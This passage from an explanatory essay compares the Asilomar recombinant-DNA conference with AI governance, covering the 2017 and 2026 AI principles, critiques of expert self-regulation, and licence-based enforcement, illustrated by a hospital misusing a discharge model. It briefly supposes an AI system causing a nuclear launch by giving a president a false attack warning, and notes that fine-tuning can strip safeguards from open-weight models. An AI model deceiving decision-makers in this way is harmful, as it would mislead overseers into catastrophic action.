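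The AI principles are aims rather than rules. The 1975 statement set levels of containment for biology experiments, including which ones needed gloves and which needed an air lock. The AI principles have no such levels and do not specify who would decide whether a system is safe enough. A government could endorse the principle on weapons and still keep building them, arguing that its rivals had started the arms race.

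The hospital could probably rank its patients for the insurer without clearly breaking any of the Asilomar principles. One principle gives people the right to control "the data they generate". Blue and Hogan point out that this leaves out data that others collect about a person, and doctors and nurses wrote most of a patient's record. Another principle prohibits applying AI to personal data in ways that "unreasonably" curtail people's liberty, but the hospital and its patients could disagree about what is reasonable.

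### The 2026 principles on nuclear and biological security

More than 100 experts met at Asilomar in April 2026 to discuss AI in the nuclear and biological fields. The conference's five-person secretariat adopted seven principles based on their discussions. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published the principles in June in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, as the first statement of a continuing "Asilomar Process".

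These principles are more specific than the 2017 list. AI must not "initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause the use of nuclear weapons", and people must be able to review and override its output even under severe time pressure. Militaries should introduce new surveillance and nuclear command systems only after showing that they reduce the risk of nuclear use. AI companies should assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. Other principles cover disinformation, attacks on nuclear and biological facilities, and the use of AI to monitor compliance with arms agreements.

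A built-in lock could enforce part of the nuclear principle. An AI system that lacks the code for a permissive action link can't arm the weapon. But even with a lock on the warhead, the system could "otherwise cause" a launch by giving a president a convincing false warning of an attack.

Of the five Asilomar documents, only the NIH guidelines attached a consequence to breaking the rules:

| Document | Who adopted it | What it asked for | Consequence of ignoring it |
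|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 letter | A committee of biologists | A halt to two kinds of experiment | Disapproval from colleagues |
| 1975 statement | The conference organisers | Containment that matches the risk | Disapproval from colleagues |
| 1976 guidelines | NIH | Specified containment, and some bans | NIH could withhold funding |
| 2017 AI principles | Conference participants, then signatories | Broad aims for research and use | None specified |
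| 2026 principles | The conference secretariat | Limits on AI in nuclear and biological security | None specified |

Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* considers using the name "Asilomar" for a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research until they have met to discuss it. The AI meetings of 2017 and 2026 would not qualify under that definition, because no moratorium preceded them.

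In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter has attracted more than 31,000 signatures, but the companies carried on. The institute began with voluntary principles and now also wants binding restrictions. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

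### Did the 1975 conference succeed?

According to Blue and Hogan's summary of his later writing, Berg thought the Asilomar conference improved laboratory safety and spared scientists stringent regulation. He attributed this success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about.

No recombinant organism has caused the epidemic that people feared in 1975. This could mean that containment worked, or that the organisms were never very dangerous. Berg and colleagues had allowed for the second possibility, writing that future research might show that many of the hazards were less serious or less likely than they suspected. The safety record alone can't establish which explanation is correct, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the rules.

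The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, commissioned the researcher Katja Grace to investigate the popular story that scientists had identified a danger early and reduced it, and what this might teach people concerned about AI (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) compares the episode with preparations for AI safety and considers social and military concerns separately from laboratory hazards. She interviewed two of the organisers, Berg and David Baltimore. Their memories are valuable evidence, but both had a reputation at stake in whether the story was true.

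Other scholars object to how the organisers set the agenda. According to Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, the organisers excluded the two most controversial uses of genetic engineering, biological warfare and the alteration of human genes. This left a technical problem that only biologists could credibly discuss, which helped them persuade politicians to let them govern themselves. Green quotes one account's conclusion that "self-interest, not altruism, was most evident at Asilomar".

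Under the Asilomar model, experts define the danger and the remedy, and everyone else learns what they decided. Ben Hurlbut, who studies the politics of science, argues that this model "gets democracy wrong". Blue and Hogan report his view that the public should help decide what a technology is for, and that the people who stand to profit from it shouldn't decide alone.

The best defense of the narrow agenda is that it made agreement possible. In four days the participants produced rules that a laboratory could apply the following week, which they probably would not have done if they had also tried to settle the ethics of altering human genes. The NIH then opened the process a little by holding a public hearing in February 1976, before it issued the guidelines. But of the 14 advisory committee members Singer lists, only one, a professor of public affairs, clearly came from outside science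 and medicine. Curtiss was also on the committee, which advised on which bacteria to certify.

Many of the original organisers eventually accepted part of the criticism. At a follow-up meeting in 2000, they and a wider group of lawyers, historians and ethicists agreed that the Asilomar model no longer suited biotechnology. Views had become too polarised for consensus, companies had too much money at stake, and the fight over genetically modified food had shown that assurances about containment didn't answer the public's other objections. Their conclusion is stronger evidence against the model than an outsider's criticism, because several of them had built it.

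Blue and Hogan argue that the 2017 principles repeat the old faults and add new ones. The conference was closed to the public, and prominent critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent. They also accuse the institute of promoting longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority, at the expense of people AI already harms. The complaint about attendance is convincing, but the one about longtermism is less so, because only five of the 23 principles are about longer-term issues and others address privacy, courts and weapons.

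### How well biology predicts AI

Bacteria and model weights are both easy to copy, but a safeguard is much harder to keep in a model than in a bacterium. An escaped χ1776 cell can regain its lost abilities only by chance, whereas someone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove many safeguards in a day by training it on new data of their choice.

Ideas also spread quickly. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A voluntary agreement among one country's leading companies might therefore control the most capable models only briefly.

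Training the largest models is so expensive that only a few companies can do it, which should make an agreement easier than it was for biologists scattered across many universities. But fine-tuning an existing model costs little, and thousands of companies and individuals can do it. Berg and colleagues foresaw a similar problem when they recommended training courses for laboratories with little experience of the methods, though such courses help careless newcomers and don't stop those who intend to break the rules.

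Commercial interests are a bigger obstacle for AI. In 1975 most of the relevant scientists worked at publicly funded institutions. Berg in 2008 urged scientists at such institutions to work out regulation with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Private companies now lead AI research, and they don't depend on NIH grants.

Google's experience shows how commercial pressure can weaken a voluntary commitment. According to Green, after employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, Google withdrew and then wrote ethical guidelines for AI. Several years later it was aggressively pursuing new defence contracts. Anthropic kept its two limits on military use despite similar pressure, but the Pentagon could turn to competitors.

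Abiri argues that governments are also tempted to drop safety rules to get ahead of one another. If they all do this, they all become less safe and none keeps its lead for long. This is a reason to want binding international rules, though the rivalry also makes them hard to negotiate.

The analogy is weakest on deliberate misuse. The participants in 1975 worried mainly about accidents, while the Soviet Union was already starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons. Air locks and weakened bacteria could not stop a government that wanted a dangerous organism. The five misuses in the hospital example are all deliberate, so a safeguard against accidents isn't enough.

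Containment also assumes that the dangerous thing stays in the laboratory. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* makes this point about crops and bacteria engineered for outdoor use, for which containment no longer necessarily means safety. A discharge model is also meant to leave the laboratory. Its developer can test it in isolation, but it has to work with real records and send letters to real doctors.

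### Comparisons of principles and built-in safeguards

Few published works directly compare the Asilomar approach with encrypted safeguards. In *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 essay for TIME, the inventor Ray Kurzweil suggested clearly defining each AI program's mission and building in encrypted safeguards against unauthorised uses. He likened this to the Asilomar guidelines and cited their safety record as a reason for optimism about AI.

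Kurzweil's comparison fits in one respect, since Asilomar did rely on a safeguard built into the organism. But he overlooks the difference between containing something and restricting what it can be used for. Nobody at Asilomar proposed a bacterium that would work for medical research but fail for weapons research. He also doesn't say in his short essay who would hold the key, which has been the main difficulty in most of the cases here.

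Green compares principles with enforcement more generally, and finds the principles too abstract to guide particular decisions. Company ethics boards often can't veto a project, and professional societies have little power to punish members who break their codes. Green cites the European Commission's expert group on AI, which asked the philosopher Thomas Metzinger to draft red lines for AI. Industry representatives wanted a more positive document, and the group removed the red lines.

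This is not clear support for built-in safeguards, because Green also criticises technology companies for offering technical solutions to social problems, and an encrypted safeguard can be one. A developer that replaces "May the hospital rank its patients?" with "Does the hospital's machine have an approved measurement?" has turned a public question into a technical one, much as the biologists did in 1975. Someone still has to decide which uses to permit, and cryptographers are no better qualified to do that than molecular biologists.

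### Enforcing an ethical code through licences

Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed combining the two approaches in *Leveraging IP for AI Governance*, published in Science in 2023. A community would write an ethical code, and developers would put it into the licences for their models and training data. An independent body would enforce the licences.

Schmit and colleagues' proposal, Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE), borrows from two uses of intellectual property, copyleft licences and patent trolling. Copyleft licences, common in open-source software, let people copy and change a work as long as they pass on the same terms. Patent trolls are companies that make no products and earn their money by suing people who infringe their patents. Schmit and colleagues want a "troll for good" that would sue people who use AI unethically.

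In the hospital's case, it might work like this:

1. The developer releases the discharge model under a licence that forbids ranking patients for insurers, and gives an independent body the right to enforce it.
2. The hospital accepts the licence. If it fine-tunes the model and shares the result, the new model carries the same restriction.
3. A clerk tells the body about the spreadsheet.
4. The body investigates and can take the hospital to court, even if the developer would rather keep a good customer.

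The fourth step is the main improvement over an ordinary responsible-AI licence, which a developer may have little reason to enforce. The body could be lenient towards users who report their own breaches, which might reveal some cases sooner.

The scheme still depends on someone noticing the misuse and on developers adopting the licence, and those with the most to lose from enforcement are the least likely to adopt it. Whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled in the United States. If it doesn't, the body could still enforce the licence as a contract against the hospital, but it would have a weaker case against someone who got the model from a third party and never agreed to the terms.

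Governments could solve part of the adoption problem the way the NIH did, by making the licence a condition of public money. A health service, for example, could refuse to buy models without the licence. This would reach companies that never apply for a research grant, if they want to sell to the health service.

### The five misuses under an Asilomar agreement

Companies that make medical AI could meet, agree on a code and promise to follow it. The code wouldn't bind someone who stole a model, but it could require every company to encrypt its weights and restrict access to them. Its security levels would work like the containment levels of 1975, with stricter requirements for more capable models. Customers or insurers could ask for proof that a company met the requirements for its level.

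A code can address the hospital's ranking more directly than any of the technical safeguards can, by forbidding the sale of patient rankings to insurers, whether they are made by a model, in a spreadsheet or by hand. If hospitals and doctors joined the agreement, a clerk would know that the request was wrong and might refuse or report it. But this depends on the clerk's courage, and the hospital could leave the agreement if the insurer paid enough.

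A buyer who retrains the model and a user who lies about a request can both ignore a code they never signed. The CAITE licence would give the enforcement body a claim against the buyer, but the body would first have to find the retrained model. It would also have trouble detecting the user's lie, because the false reason might look ordinary in the records.

The code might do most to restrain the developer. A company that has publicly promised to limit the model to discharge summaries risks its reputation if it sells the model for ranking patients, and colleagues at other companies can object. If the promise is only voluntary, the company can accept the embarrassment and change the mission anyway. If it has given an independent body the right to enforce the promise, it would also have to win in court.
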